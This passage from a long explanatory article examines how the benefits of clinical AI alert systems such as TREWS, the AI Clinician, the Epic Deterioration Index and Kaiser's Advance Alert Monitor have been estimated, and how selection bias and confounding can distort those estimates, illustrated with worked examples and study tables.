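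The analysis also selects patients by what happened after the alert. To be included, patients had to meet the criteria for sepsis, which depend partly on doctors' orders, and receive their first antibiotic within 24 hours of the alert. Suppose TREWS flags 200 patients who have the same infection and the same abnormal kidney result, and the alert makes no difference to anyone's survival. Doctors confirm 100 of the alerts and immediately order cultures and antibiotics, so all 100 patients enter the analysis, and 6 die. Of the other 100, 70 recover without antibiotics and never count as sepsis cases. The remaining 30 get worse, receive antibiotics that evening and enter the analysis, and 6 die. Mortality is 6% in the confirmed group and 20% in the comparison group. Adjusting for the patients' condition at the time of the alert would not remove this difference, because their condition was identical.

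Selection can also hide a real benefit. If prompt treatment stops a confirmed patient from developing organ failure, that patient may never meet the criteria, and the confirmed group loses a patient who did well. Patients who die before getting antibiotics, or who get them after more than 24 hours, drop out of the comparison group, which makes that group's outcomes look better. The published figures don't show which of these effects is larger.

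The comparison group also mixes patients whose doctors dismissed the alert, patients whose doctors confirmed it late, and patients whose alert nobody evaluated. Henry and colleagues report that 740 of 3,775 comparable sepsis patients had no evaluation within three hours. In a stricter subset of these patients, clinicians dismissed the alert in 29% of prompt evaluations. If that share applied to all 3,035 promptly evaluated patients, about 880 would have had their alert dismissed, which is roughly a little over half of the comparison group.

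When a doctor dismissed an alert, the doctor had seen it and disagreed. Comparing these patients with those whose alerts were confirmed partly measures the benefit of a correct diagnosis by the doctor, which inflates the apparent effect of the alert. Late or missing evaluations can bias the result in either direction. Clinicians were less likely to evaluate an alert promptly when their unit had received many alerts in the past day, and patients on a busy unit may do worse for other reasons, which would make the alert look more useful. But the comparison group also includes patients whose doctor treated them quickly without opening the alert page, which makes the alert look less useful.

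Grouping patients by whether a clinician confirmed the alert seems to affect the measured difference in time to treatment. After adjustment, patients with a confirmed alert received an antibiotic order 1.85 hours sooner than the rest. The difference was 1.12 hours when the researchers instead grouped patients by whether a doctor had entered any evaluation within three hours, either confirming or dismissing the alert. The second comparison is fairer because the grouping does not depend on the diagnosis, although it still depends on who had time to answer.

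### An alert decided by flipping coins

Nemati, Shashikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Randomized Clinical Trials or Convenient Controls*, showed that a similar design can produce a large apparent benefit from an alert that does not exist. They took past emergency department records from two health systems and gave each patient an imaginary alert at a random time, chosen by repeated coin flips starting at triage. Patients who already had a lactate result above 1 mmol/L at that time had a 60% chance of being put in the "study arm". Everyone else, including patients without a lactate result, went into the "control arm". As in the TREWS study, the researchers kept only patients who met the sepsis criteria and received their first antibiotic within 24 hours after the alert.

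| | First system, study arm | First system, control arm | Second system, study arm | Second system, control arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 658 | 2,745 | 1,614 | 5,942 |
| Median hours to antibiotics | 2.2 | 4.6 | 1.7 | 3.3 |
| Died in hospital | 3.3% | 6.4% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

No clinician saw any of these alerts, yet patients in the study arm got antibiotics sooner and died less often. After adjustment for age, sex, other illnesses, lactate level and measures of severity, the odds of death in the control arm were still 2.21 times those in the study arm in the first system and 1.6 times in the second. Nemati and colleagues report that the difference disappeared once they also adjusted for whether a patient had a lactate result at all, but they give no figures for this. They point out that the TREWS study did not make this adjustment.

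The experiment proves that this design can produce such a result, but it doesn't show that this happened at Johns Hopkins. The researchers deliberately sorted patients by lactate, and their rule put every patient without a lactate result into the control arm. Doctors using TREWS considered many signs, and some confirmed sepsis without a lactate result. Repeating the TREWS analysis while adjusting for whether staff had ordered a lactate test before the alert would show how much of the 3.3-point difference remains.

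Both teams have commercial interests in the field. Nemati and Shashikumar co-founded a start-up, Healcisio. Henry, Johns Hopkins University and Suchi Saria, the senior TREWS researcher, are entitled to revenue under a licence agreement with Bayesian Health, which Saria founded.

### What the 3.3 points can mean

Every patient in the TREWS study was in a hospital where the system was running, so the estimate compares prompt confirmation with everything else that can happen after an alert. It does not compare hospitals with and without TREWS. Even if confirmed and unconfirmed patients had been otherwise alike, the 3.3 points would be the effect of a doctor recognising sepsis promptly, which some doctors would have done without the system.

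If the alert lowered the risk of death by 3.3 percentage points for each of the 4,220 confirmed patients, it prevented about 139 deaths. But if doctors would have recognised 80% of these cases just as quickly without it, the alert prevented about 28 deaths, or 0.4 per 100 patients in the analysis. Nobody knows the true percentage, because the study has no patients whose doctors worked without the alert.

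The calculation also leaves out patients whom TREWS wrongly flagged and sepsis patients whom it never flagged. Henry and colleagues acknowledge that they could not measure how many patients received unnecessary antibiotics because of an alert. Nemati and colleagues point out that the sepsis patients TREWS missed died less often than the confirmed patients. The missed cases were probably milder, so this does not mean the alert is harmful, but it shows how much a raw comparison depends on the group chosen for it.

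Later articles often omit these qualifications. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine*, a 2025 review, presents the result as evidence that acting on alerts within three hours reduced mortality. Mirugwe calls the study a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality, and contrasts it with the poor results of the Epic model. But the Epic figures measure how well a model's scores predict sepsis, while the TREWS figure compares deaths among patients whose doctors responded differently to alerts, so the contrast does not show that either model is better. Papareddy, Jessurun Lobo and colleagues (2025), in *Transforming sepsis management*, warn that the lack of a control group without TREWS limits any conclusion about cause, but later write that TREWS "demonstrated mortality benefit". A 2026 review, *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, is more careful,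 and notes that confounding may remain because nobody randomised the clinicians' responses.

Johns Hopkins may have the data for a better comparison. Before each launch, TREWS ran in the background while the technical team checked the number of alerts, and the five hospitals went live at different times. Researchers could compare deaths among all the patients TREWS flagged, confirmed or not, before and after each launch, and use the hospitals that had not yet launched to account for general trends. This would estimate the effect of switching the system on without dividing patients by whether their doctors confirmed the alert.

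### Two hospitals with the same records

Knowing how clinicians responded to alerts is as important for judging a model's accuracy as for judging its benefit. Suppose hospital A uses the model from the earlier example, which has a PPV of 40% for deterioration without treatment. Staff treat 150 of the 200 flagged patients, so 50 deteriorate instead of 80. Hospital B uses a worse model, with a PPV of 25%. It also flags 200 patients, but staff ignore the alerts and treat none of them, and 50 deteriorate. In both hospitals, 20 of the 800 unflagged patients deteriorate.

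Every measure of observed accuracy is therefore the same in both hospitals, including a PPV of 25%. Yet switching off the alerts would cause 30 additional deteriorations in hospital A and none in hospital B. Hospital A should keep its model, and hospital B needs to find out whether its staff would act on a better one.

A third hospital, C, makes the problem harder. It has the same model as A, and its staff also ignore the alerts, but its doctors spot and treat the same 150 patients on their own judgement. The table shows which additional records would distinguish the three hospitals.

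| Record | Hospital A | Hospital B | Hospital C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events among the 200 flagged patients, live | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Flagged patients who received the treatment | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Events among flagged patients who went untreated | 20 of 50 (40%) | 50 of 200 (25%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Flagged patients whom staff treated after opening the alert | 150 | 0 | 0 |
| Events among 200 flagged patients in an earlier silent period | 80 | 50 | 50 |

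Treatment records distinguish hospital B from the other two, but not A from C. Results from a silent period distinguish A from both B and C, so the two sources together identify all three hospitals, provided that the patients and the rest of their care stayed the same after the launch. The silent-period results alone can't distinguish B from C, because C's doctors were already treating patients before the launch.

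The event rates among untreated patients equal the models' true PPVs only because staff again chose whom to treat without regard to severity. If severity had influenced their choices, researchers would also need a record of their reasons to weight the patients.

A log of opened alerts can mislead when used to separate A from C, because some doctors act on an alert without opening it and others open it after they have made up their minds. TREWS has an unusually good log, but it still cannot show whether a doctor who confirmed sepsis would have missed it without the alert. A hospital can get the most reliable record by hiding the alerts for randomly chosen patients and comparing their outcomes with those of the other patients.

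### Fewest deaths where doctors' doses matched the AI Clinician's

The AI Clinician recommends treatment instead of predicting an event. Intensive care doctors treat sepsis with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, but disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) tried to find the best doses from past patients' records using reinforcement learning, a method that learns from the results of sequences of decisions.

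*Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, a 2023 study of how clinicians respond to such advice, summarises the method. The system sorts patients' conditions into 750 states and considers 25 possible treatments in each. From the records, it estimates how likely each treatment is to move a patient from one state to another, and finally to survival or death. For each four-hour period, it recommends the treatment with the highest expected long-term survival for the patient's state.

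Komorowski and colleagues reported that, in a separate set of patients, mortality was lowest among those whose doctors had given the doses the AI Clinician would have recommended. None of these doctors had seen the recommendations, so the comparison is even further from a test of the advice than the one at Johns Hopkins, where doctors responded to a real alert.

Agreement between doctors and the system can be associated with survival even if the dose has no effect. Suppose 800 of 1,000 patients are mildly ill. The system recommends no vasopressor for them, doctors give none, and 40 die. The other 200 are severely ill, and 40% of them will die whatever the dose. Doctors choose among five doses for these patients, and the system's recommendation matches their choice in 40 cases, only by chance.

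| | Patients | Deaths | Mortality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses match | 840 | 56 | 6.7% |
| Doses differ | 160 | 64 | 40% |

Mortality is six times as high where the doctor's dose differs from the system's, but only because doctors and the system tend to agree about patients who need little treatment. Researchers nevertheless treated this pattern as evidence in favor of such systems' advice, both before and after the AI Clinician appeared. *Continuous State-Space Models for Optimal Sepsis Treatment* (2017) takes the low mortality at matching doses as a sign of "the validity of the learned policy". *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) infers from the same pattern that survival could improve if doctors acted on the system's advice.

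Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticised the AI Clinician in *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. Two of the co-authors, Nemati and Shashikumar, later criticised the TREWS study. In a reply, *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) conceded a weakness in the plot of mortality against dose difference. The plot averages the difference over a patient's whole stay, so a patient who received one litre of fluid too much and later one litre too little counts as having matched the recommendations perfectly. Adding up the differences without letting them cancel changed the plot.

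### Scoring a policy that nobody followed

The AI Clinician's developers also had a more formal argument, which does not rely on the plot. They estimated how many patients would survive under the system's policy by weighted importance sampling. Each patient's history receives a weight, and the policy's value is the weighted average of the outcomes:

value = Σ (w × R) / Σ w.

R is the patient's outcome, scored from −100 for death to +100 for survival. The weight w is the product of one ratio for each four-hour period of the stay. Each ratio is the chance that the policy would give the recorded dose, divided by the chance that doctors would give it. Patients therefore count the most when their doctors happened to treat them as the policy recommends.

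If a policy always gives its recommended dose, a single mismatch with the doctor's dose reduces a patient's weight to zero. Stays in the AI Clinician's data averaged about 14 periods. If each dose had an independent 80% chance of matching the recommendation, only 4.4% of patients with 14-period stays would match throughout. Softer versions of the method give the other patients a small weight, but a few patients still largely determine the result, and they may well be those who needed the least treatment.

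Jeter and colleagues tested a policy of giving no drugs to anyone, and in most of their runs it scored higher than what doctors had done. Komorowski and colleagues replied that the score for such a policy uses only patients who received no drugs, and these are the healthiest patients. They argued that this bias could not explain their own result, because the AI Clinician recommends vasopressors more often than doctors use them, and would have recommended no treatment if the bias were strong.

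That reply is only partly convincing. The bias arises when researchers score a policy. The AI Clinician had chosen its recommendations by a different calculation, so they could look reasonable while the score was still too high. A policy that uses more drugs will not match only untreated patients, but among patients in the same recorded state, it may still match those who are healthier in ways that the 750 states do not capture. *Offline reinforcement learning with uncertainty for treatment strategies in sepsis* (2021) found the same problem with a different system. Its scoring gave "zero intervention" a value not significantly different from that of the doctors' own treatment.

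Komorowski and colleagues also defended the system on the grounds of overlap, because they had limited it to treatments that doctors used fairly often. In 513 of the 750 states, doctors chose the recommended treatment in more than 5% of recorded decisions. In the other 237 they chose it in at most 5%, so there is least evidence for the recommendation where it differs most from practice. Komorowski and colleagues said the system was far from ready for clinical use and needed prospective tests. Six years later, Papareddy and colleagues still listed it among the systems that had been evaluated only retrospectively.

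### When doctors adapt the advice

Recent research on dosing systems tests what doctors do with the advice. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) first used weighted importance sampling to score a newer system on 6,928 past patients. Its policy scored 2.97 points better than the doctors' decisions overall, but 2.98 points worse in patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. The worse score in these patients could be due to chance, but the system's advantage was significantly smaller for them than for other patients. A good average score can therefore hide poor advice for the patients whose doctors most need help.

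The researchers then gave 228 American critical care physicians up to six complex written cases. The physicians chose doses of fluids and vasopressors, and five sepsis experts had rated every possible choice in advance. Physicians who saw a single recommendation chose optimally in 56.3% of decisions, compared with 47.1% for those without advice, a difference that could be due to chance. If they had always followed the recommendation, only 31.8% of their choices would have been optimal. Evaluating the system alone would not have shown how much better the physicians did than the advice they received.

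They did so partly by adapting the recommendation. When it was poor, 38.8% of choices were one step away from it on the grid of possible doses, compared with 25.5% among physicians without advice. This difference was not statistically significant, but the adapted choices were far more often optimal than choices further away. Several physicians wrote that a recommendation they disagreed with had made them reconsider the case.

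These were written cases, so no patient's outcome depended on the choices. But the experiment shows that, in a hospital using such a system, whether a dose matched the advice would not reliably indicate whether the advice influenced it. A physician who started from poor advice and improved on it would count as not having followed it, although the advice shaped the decision. A match could also occur without any influence, since physicians chose the recommended treatment in 8.0% of decisions when they had not seen the recommendation, compared with 26.8% when they had.

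## The Epic Deterioration Index: using the alert threshold and the rollout date

The TREWS study grouped patients by whether a clinician had confirmed the alert, a decision clinicians made after looking at the patient. Researchers can avoid this problem by grouping patients by something nobody at the bedside chose, such as the score at which the software sends an alert or the date a hospital switched it on. They have used both approaches with the Epic Deterioration Index, a model built into Epic's record software. Every 15 minutes it combines 31 measurements, including vital signs and laboratory results, into a score from 0 to 100. A high score means a high risk that a ward patient will need a rapid response team (staff who rush to patients in trouble), move to intensive care, have a cardiac arrest or die. *Validation of a Proprietary Deterioration Index Model and Performance in Hospitalized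 Adults* (2023) reports that hundreds of hospitals have adopted the index since 2017 and that the best score for triggering an alert remains unclear.

### Patients just above and just below the threshold

Suppose a hospital sends an alert when the score reaches 65. A patient who peaks at 64.8 and one who peaks at 65.2 are almost equally ill, and a slightly different blood pressure reading could have reversed their order. But staff receive an alert only about the second patient. If patients just above 65 do clearly better than those just below it, the alert is the likely reason. Researchers call this comparison regression discontinuity.

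They begin by working out how often patients at each score had the outcome. The invented figures below are for transfers to intensive care.

| Highest score | Alert sent | Transferred |
|---|---|---|
| 61 to 63 | No | 24% |
| 63 to 65 | No | 26% |
| 65 to 67 | Yes | 20% |
| 67 to 69 | Yes | 22% |

They then fit one line to the patients below the threshold and another to the patients above it, and extend both to 65. Below the threshold, the transfer rate rises by one percentage point for each point of score, so that line reaches 27% at 65. The other line reaches 19%, so the estimated effect of the alert is a reduction of 8 percentage points. Comparing the average rates of the two groups, 25% and 21%, would give a reduction of only 4 percentage points, because patients above the threshold are sicker.

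In symbols, with S for the score and Y for the outcome, the estimate is

effect at 65 = (limit of E[Y | S = s] as s falls to 65) − (limit of E[Y | S = s] as s rises to 65).

This equals the average effect of the alert on patients with a score of 65, if patients' expected outcomes with and without an alert both change smoothly with the score. Researchers don't need to know why doctors treated some patients and not others, because those reasons should not change abruptly at 65 unless the alert causes the change.

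Analysts have to decide how far from the threshold to include patients. A narrow band contains very similar patients but few of them, so the estimate is imprecise. Widening the band adds patients, but the estimate then depends on whether a straight line describes well how outcomes change with the score.

Analysts can also test the assumption of smoothness by checking whether the number of patients jumps at the threshold. If nurses were worried about some patients with scores of 64 and remeasured their blood pressure until the alert went off, those patients would bunch just above 65. Analysts also check characteristics that an alert cannot change, such as age, since a jump in age at 65 would mean that patients on either side of the threshold differed from the start.

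Teams do not always act when a patient crosses the threshold, a problem called imperfect compliance. Suppose teams review 60% of patients just above the threshold and 10% of those just below it, and the transfer rate is 5 percentage points lower just above the threshold. The 5 points are the effect of sending the alert. Dividing them by the 50-point difference in reviews gives 10 points, the effect of a review on patients whom teams reviewed only because of the alert. This calculation is valid only if the alert affects transfers entirely through reviews. If the alert also leads a nurse to check on patients without recording a review, the 10-point estimate is too high.

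### Fewer escalations at Stanford

*Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* (Gallo, Shieh and colleagues, 2024) used this method at Stanford Hospital. When a patient's score reached 65, the software alerted the nurse and the physician, who were meant to meet, work through a checklist of possible causes and consider preventive steps. The programme required no particular treatment. It started in four general medical units on three dates in 2021, and the study covers the 9,938 adults who stayed in those units up to November 2022.

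The researchers took each patient's highest score before any escalation or death, and compared the 963 patients whose highest score was within 7 points of 65. They defined an escalation as a rapid response call, a transfer to intensive care or a cardiac arrest.

| Outcome | Difference at 65, in percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Escalation | −10.4 | −20.1 to −0.8 |
| Escalation or death in hospital | −7.0 | −16.6 to 2.6 |
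| Transfer to intensive care | −7.5 | −16.7 to 1.6 |
| Rapid response call or cardiac arrest | −4.1 | −11.3 to 3.1 |
| Death in hospital | −0.4 | −6.4 to 5.6 |
| Escalation, while scores were silent | +2.7 | −3.7 to 9.1 |

The alert reduced escalations by 10.4 percentage points, but the confidence interval runs from almost no effect to a fall of 20 points. The study is too small to show whether deaths changed.

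The result passed the usual checks. There was no sign of bunching at 65, and age, other illnesses and the timing of the highest score did not jump there. The last row of the table shows no significant jump among patients whose scores staff did not see, either in the same units before the launch or in other units that had not launched. The estimate also depended little on the choice of band. A standard procedure suggested 6.09 points, which gave a fall of 11.9, but the researchers preferred 7 because an unusual data point seemed to have influenced the procedure. The estimates favoured the alert at every width from 1 to 15 points, although the intervals included zero for bands wider than 9.

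Some patients who scored above 65 were receiving comfort care only and were not eligible for the programme. The data did not identify them, so compliance could not be fully measured. The researchers kept these patients in the analysis, as a trial does with participants who never take the drug. This probably makes the effect look smaller.

Using each patient's highest score creates a less obvious problem, because an alert can change the scores that follow it. Gallo and colleagues expected this to hide some of the benefit, since treatment that lowers later scores would leave sicker patients just above 65. But it can also make the alert look more effective than it is. Suppose 100 patients would peak just above 65 without an alert, and 30 of them would go to intensive care at that point. The alert leads doctors to try treatment on the ward first. For 10 of the 30, this only postpones the transfer,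 and their scores climb to 80 during the delay. The group just above 65 now has 20 transfers among 90 patients, or 22% instead of 30%, although the alert prevented no transfers. The test on silent scores cannot detect this distortion, because those scores triggered no alerts.

### When the alert itself can cause or replace an escalation

Escalation, like a recorded diagnosis of sepsis, depends partly on a clinician's decision. An alert can prompt a nurse to call the rapid response team when they otherwise would not have, which would add escalations above the threshold and make a useful programme look worse. An alert can also bring a doctor to the bedside, so that nobody needs to call the team. The patient then counts as having avoided an escalation, even if they became just as ill.

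A patient who dies on the ward without a call or a transfer counts as having had no escalation. When the researchers counted deaths as well, the estimated benefit shrank from 10.4 to 7.0 points. The difference may be due to chance or to the slightly different bands used in the analyses, but it would also arise if some teams met about a patient and agreed with the family not to move the patient to intensive care. Such decisions may have been right, but they would not have prevented deterioration.

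### What the threshold can show about the model

The 10.4-point estimate applies to patients with scores near 65. Of the 771 patients who reached the threshold, 350 had a highest score within 7 points of it, and the rest scored higher. Gallo and colleagues suggest that an alert may add little for those higher-scoring patients because staff can already see they are in trouble. Patients with low scores may be at too little risk to benefit from an alert. The hospital chose 65 because PPV and sensitivity were both about 20% at that threshold in an earlier validation. With sensitivity that low, most patients who deteriorated never triggered an alert, so the programme could not have helped them.

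The estimate also measures the combined effect of the score, the alert and the meeting between nurse and physician. If the meeting helps most patients, even random scores would produce a jump at the threshold. An accurate model would produce none if doctors already knew about the patients it flagged. The jump is therefore evidence about the benefit of acting at a score of 65, but it gives almost no information about how well the index ranks patients.

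Patients just below the threshold receive no alert, so their event rate shows how often patients with a score of about 65 get worse under usual care. A hospital can use this rate to check the model's calibration while the alert is live, but only at that score. The rate is not the untreated risk if doctors already treat some of these patients on their own judgement.

### Kaiser Permanente's staggered launch

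Researchers can also estimate a model's effect using its launch date instead of the alert threshold. The simplest way is to compare patients before and after a hospital switches the model on, but anything else that changed in the meantime also affects the result. Comparison with hospitals that have not yet launched can help to separate the model's effect from those other changes. If mortality falls from 20% to 15% in a hospital that launches and from 20% to 18% over the same months in one that is still waiting, the estimated effect is a reduction of 3 percentage points, not 5. This assumes that mortality would have followed the same trend in both hospitals without the launch. *Predicting and Responding to Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Patients*, the protocol for the Stanford programme, planned a design of this kind, called a stepped wedge, in which wards switch over at successive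 dates.

The largest example is the Advance Alert Monitor, the hourly system at Kaiser Permanente's Northern California hospitals that Schuler and colleagues described. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar and colleagues, 2020) evaluated its launch in 19 hospitals between August 2016 and January 2019, after a pilot in two others. The system sends an alert at a score of 5, which means the patient has at least an 8% risk of deteriorating within 12 hours. Ward staff do not see the scores. Nurses working remotely check the patient's record and contact a rapid response nurse on the ward, who assesses the patient and calls the physician. The physician may start a rescue treatment, arrange palliative care, or both.

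The researchers later calculated scores for all patients, including those in hospitals that had not yet launched the system, to identify who would have triggered an alert had it been running. These patients formed the comparison group, together with similar patients from the year before the first launch. The analysis included everyone who reached the threshold, whether or not anyone acted on the alert, which avoids the bias that arose when the TREWS researchers grouped patients by their clinicians' responses.

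| | Alerts live | Alerts not yet live |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays that reached the threshold | 15,487 | 28,462 |
| Admitted to intensive care | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Died in hospital | 9.8% | 14.4% |
| Died within 30 days of the alert | 15.8% | 20.4% |

After adjustment for the patients' condition, differences between hospitals and trends over time, the risk of dying within 30 days was 16% lower with live alerts (relative risk 0.84, 95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimate that the programme prevented about 520 deaths a year.

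If a programme arranges palliative care earlier, more patients may die at home or in a hospice, and hospital mortality falls without any lives saved. Counting deaths for 30 days, wherever they occur, guards against this error. At Kaiser, the difference between the two groups was 4.6 points by either measure, so a shift in where patients died does not explain the result.

Time trends are harder to rule out as an explanation. In the six hospitals that launched last, mortality fell from about 20% to about 11% in the first few months, compared with a fall of 5 points in each of the first two. The figures from before launch are averages over more than three years, so an improvement across all the hospitals would produce this pattern. Part of the fall may also be an artefact, because the researchers counted missing outcomes as favourable, and patients flagged in the last month of the study may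 not have had 30 days of follow-up. The adjustment for time trends should remove most of the effect of any general improvement, and it partly explains why the adjusted reduction in risk is 16% when the raw figures imply 23%.

The launch order was not fully random either. The three hospitals with the most expected deaths and other poor outcomes went first, in random order, and practical and geographic considerations determined the order of the other 16. If managers launched earlier at hospitals where staff were already improving care, adjusting for an average trend would not fully correct for the resulting bias.

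Escobar and colleagues found no consistent change in the care of flagged patients that could explain the lower mortality, and they could not rule out a broader change in hospital culture as the cause. Mortality among patients who never reached the threshold barely changed, with a relative risk of 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02), which counts against a general improvement. But each launch also brought training and round-the-clock cover by rapid response nurses who had no other patients. These nurses might have saved lives even if staff had picked out patients without a model, and no comparison based on launch dates can separate the nurses' effect from the model's.

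### RWJBarnabas before and after the launch

The largest study of benefit from the Epic Deterioration Index comes from RWJBarnabas Health, a New Jersey hospital group, and appeared in *NEJM AI* in July 2026. In its account of the study, RWJBarnabas Health (2026) reports that mortality among 23,132 high-risk patients in 11 hospitals fell from 23.1% before the launch to 18.6% after it. After adjustment for the patients' risk, the odds of dying in hospital were 18% lower. RWJBarnabas describes a before-and-after comparison and mentions no control group of hospitals still waiting for the launch.

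The rollout could have provided such a group. *RWJBarnabas sees 15% drop in mortality with Epic predictive tool*, a 2024 article in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that the health system began a pilot at its main hospital in May 2023, added three hospitals later that year and went live everywhere in March 2024. For most of a year, mortality at the hospitals still waiting could have shown the trend without the alerts. If the study relied only on patients' risk scores to make the two periods comparable, a general fall in mortality would count as a benefit of the index.

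A change in who counts as high-risk could also lower mortality among high-risk patients. A patient is high-risk at a score of about 60 or more, and the score depends on what staff enter in the record. If nurses recorded vital signs more often after training, more patients would briefly score above 60. Mortality in this group would then fall without any lives saved, as it does when a hospital starts recording milder cases of sepsis. If all the extra patients survived, flagging 24% more patients would produce the whole fall from 23.1% to 18.6%.

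The published figures suggest this explains some of the fall. The raw percentages imply 24% lower odds of death, and the adjustment reduced this to 18%, so the patients flagged after the launch were on average at lower recorded risk. Whether the adjustment was sufficient depends on how consistently the researchers identified patients in the two periods. Becker's reports that the team changed the alerts because they were too sensitive, and that the group was still installing Epic's record system and expected to finish in October 2024. *RWJBarnabas Links Real-Time Epic EDI Alerts Directly to Rapid Response Teams* (Pennic, 2026) reports that the software also suppressed alerts for patients who were already receiving intensive or comfort care, or who had triggered a rapid response or sepsis alert in the previous six hours. A fair comparison would apply the same rules to the old records. Kaiser's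 researchers avoided much of this problem by recalculating the scores in both periods from the same database.

Care changed at RWJBarnabas. The alert went directly to the rapid response team's phones, and the share of high-risk stays with a rapid response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, while transfers to intensive care did not rise significantly. This is better evidence of a mechanism than Kaiser had. The choice of outcome also matters, because a study that counted rapid response calls as bad events, as the Stanford study did, would have recorded this 12.2-point increase as harm.

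But the extra calls can hardly explain the whole fall in deaths. An 18% reduction in the odds of death would lower mortality by about 3.3 percentage points from its original level. If the alerts saved lives only through the additional 12.2 calls per 100 stays, more than one in four of those calls would have had to save a life. More plausibly, the alerts also brought teams sooner to patients who would have had a call anyway, other changes helped, or the patients differed in ways the adjustment missed.

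Other changes accompanied the alerts. The researchers credit staff education, greater awareness and alerts in the record as well as the automatic notifications, and the senior author said the benefit came from "the partnership around the algorithm". *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality* (Perry, 2026) quotes the paper's call for research into which elements of rapid response teams lead to successful rescue. A before-and-after comparison cannot prove that the combination of scores and mobile notifications caused the reduction, though Pennic writes that the study "proved" this.

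Siddhartha Singh, Purushottam Laud and colleagues (2023), in *Effect of Implementing a Commercial Electronic Early Warning System on Outcomes*, studied 53,229 stays at another hospital, a 700-bed academic centre, before and after it introduced a commercial warning score. Bedside staff could see the scores, and remote nurses watched them around the clock. The researchers used regression discontinuity, here looking for a jump in outcomes at the launch date instead of at an alert threshold. They found no significant change in deaths, rapid response calls or cardiac arrest calls. A jump at the launch date is less likely to reflect a slow trend, but the method can miss a benefit that grows gradually as staff learn to use the scores.

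Some hospitals can use units without alerts as a control group. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, a 2026 review, describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, another deterioration alert. The study compared the change in outcomes among 13,649 general medicine admissions with the change in specialist units that had no alerts. Patients in specialist units have different illnesses, but a new hospital-wide policy would affect both groups.

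### Six warning scores at Yale

*Early Warning Scores With and Without Artificial Intelligence* (Edelson, Churpek and colleagues, 2024) measured how well the Epic index predicts deterioration, which none of these studies does. It compared six scores on the same 362,926 hospital stays at seven campuses of the Yale New Haven Health System. A patient counted as deteriorating if they moved from the ward to intensive care, or died on the ward, within 24 hours of a score. The table gives the PPV and the median warning time at thresholds with nearly equal specificity.

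| Score | Displayed to staff in the study | AUROC | PPV | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eCART | No | 0.895 | 23.3% | 11 hours |
| NEWS2 | No | 0.831 | 15.8% | 6 hours |
| NEWS | No | 0.829 | 19.1% | 8 hours |
| Rothman Index | Yes | 0.828 | 16.6% | 0 hours |
| Epic Deterioration Index | Yes | 0.808 | 14.5% | 1 hour |
| MEWS | No | 0.757 | 16.9% | 5 hours |

NEWS, a simple score that a nurse can add up by hand, did better than the Epic index, but the two were not tested under the same conditions. The hospitals had calculated the Epic and Rothman scores live and displayed them to clinicians, while the researchers calculated the other four, including NEWS, from the records afterwards. Rapid response nurses at four of the seven campuses also received mobile alerts, though the article's main text does not name the score that triggered them. Staff who acted on a displayed score may have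 prevented some of the events it predicted, making the score look worse, or moved more of the flagged patients to intensive care, making it look better.

Edelson and colleagues acknowledge the problem but find it reassuring that results were similar with and without mobile alerts. Their figures support this. The Epic index's AUROC was 0.012 to 0.031 lower than that of NEWS at the four campuses with alerts, and 0.012 to 0.057 lower at the other three. If the alerts had made the index look less accurate, the gap should have been wider where nurses received them. This comparison does not account for the display of scores in the record, which may have influenced staff at all seven campuses.

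The size of the gap in PPV is another reason to doubt that display explains it. To account for the whole gap, staff responses would have had to prevent about a quarter of the events among patients the index flagged and none among those NEWS flagged. At Kaiser, a full programme with dedicated nurses reduced intensive care admissions among flagged patients by only 9% and deaths by 16%. The index therefore probably ranked patients less well than NEWS at Yale, although the difference in AUROC was small.

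The index's poor result is compatible with the benefit at Stanford, where the study tested whether an alert at 65 helped the patients who reached that score. In the Yale data, a threshold of 65 would have caught only 30% of deteriorations. Edelson and colleagues also note that the index appeared to do better than NEWS in two earlier studies. One of them, at Vanderbilt University, counted rapid response calls as deterioration, which may have favoured the index if clinicians could see its score when they decided to call.

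eCART's strong result also warrants some caution. Edelson and Churpek hold a patent on eCART, and Edelson has a stake in the company AgileMD. The researchers calculated eCART scores from completed records, so the comparison does not show how it would perform when results arrive late or staff respond to its alerts.

A Danish study of about 2.1 million hospital encounters tried to correct for treatment instead of assuming that it made little difference. As Yesil (2026) summarises in *AI Early Warning Scores Only Help High-Risk Patients*, researchers weighted patients by their chance of treatment and compared NEWS with a machine learning model that also used laboratory results and medical history. Across all patients, the model correctly identified at most 1.9 more deaths per 10,000 than NEWS. Among patients with a NEWS of 7 or more, it identified 78.1 more. Staff are also most likely to treat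 these patients, often for reasons they never write down, so the weighting is least reliable in the group where the model seems most useful.

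## Hiding the alert from some clinicians: randomised trials in Saudi Arabia, the United States and Kenya

Kaiser Permanente's researchers had to work out afterwards which patients in the waiting hospitals would have triggered an alert, and much of the launch order was based on practical considerations. A trial can avoid both problems by calculating the alert for every patient but displaying it only to randomly chosen clinicians. Researchers can then see what happens to flagged patients when nobody receives the warning, a comparison that the TREWS study lacked.

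Randomising individual patients would require the fewest patients, but a nurse who sees alerts for some patients will probably start to watch the others differently too. Many trials therefore randomise clinicians, wards or whole hospitals. A stepped-wedge trial randomises the order in which wards switch from hidden to visible alerts, so researchers can compare wards that have switched with wards that have not in the same month, and can compare each ward before and after its switch.

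Simple averages can mislead in this design because most of the data with hidden alerts come from the early months and most of the data with visible alerts come from the late months. Suppose two wards of equal size take part for three periods while a pandemic makes patients sicker, and the alert lowers mortality by one percentage point.

| | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
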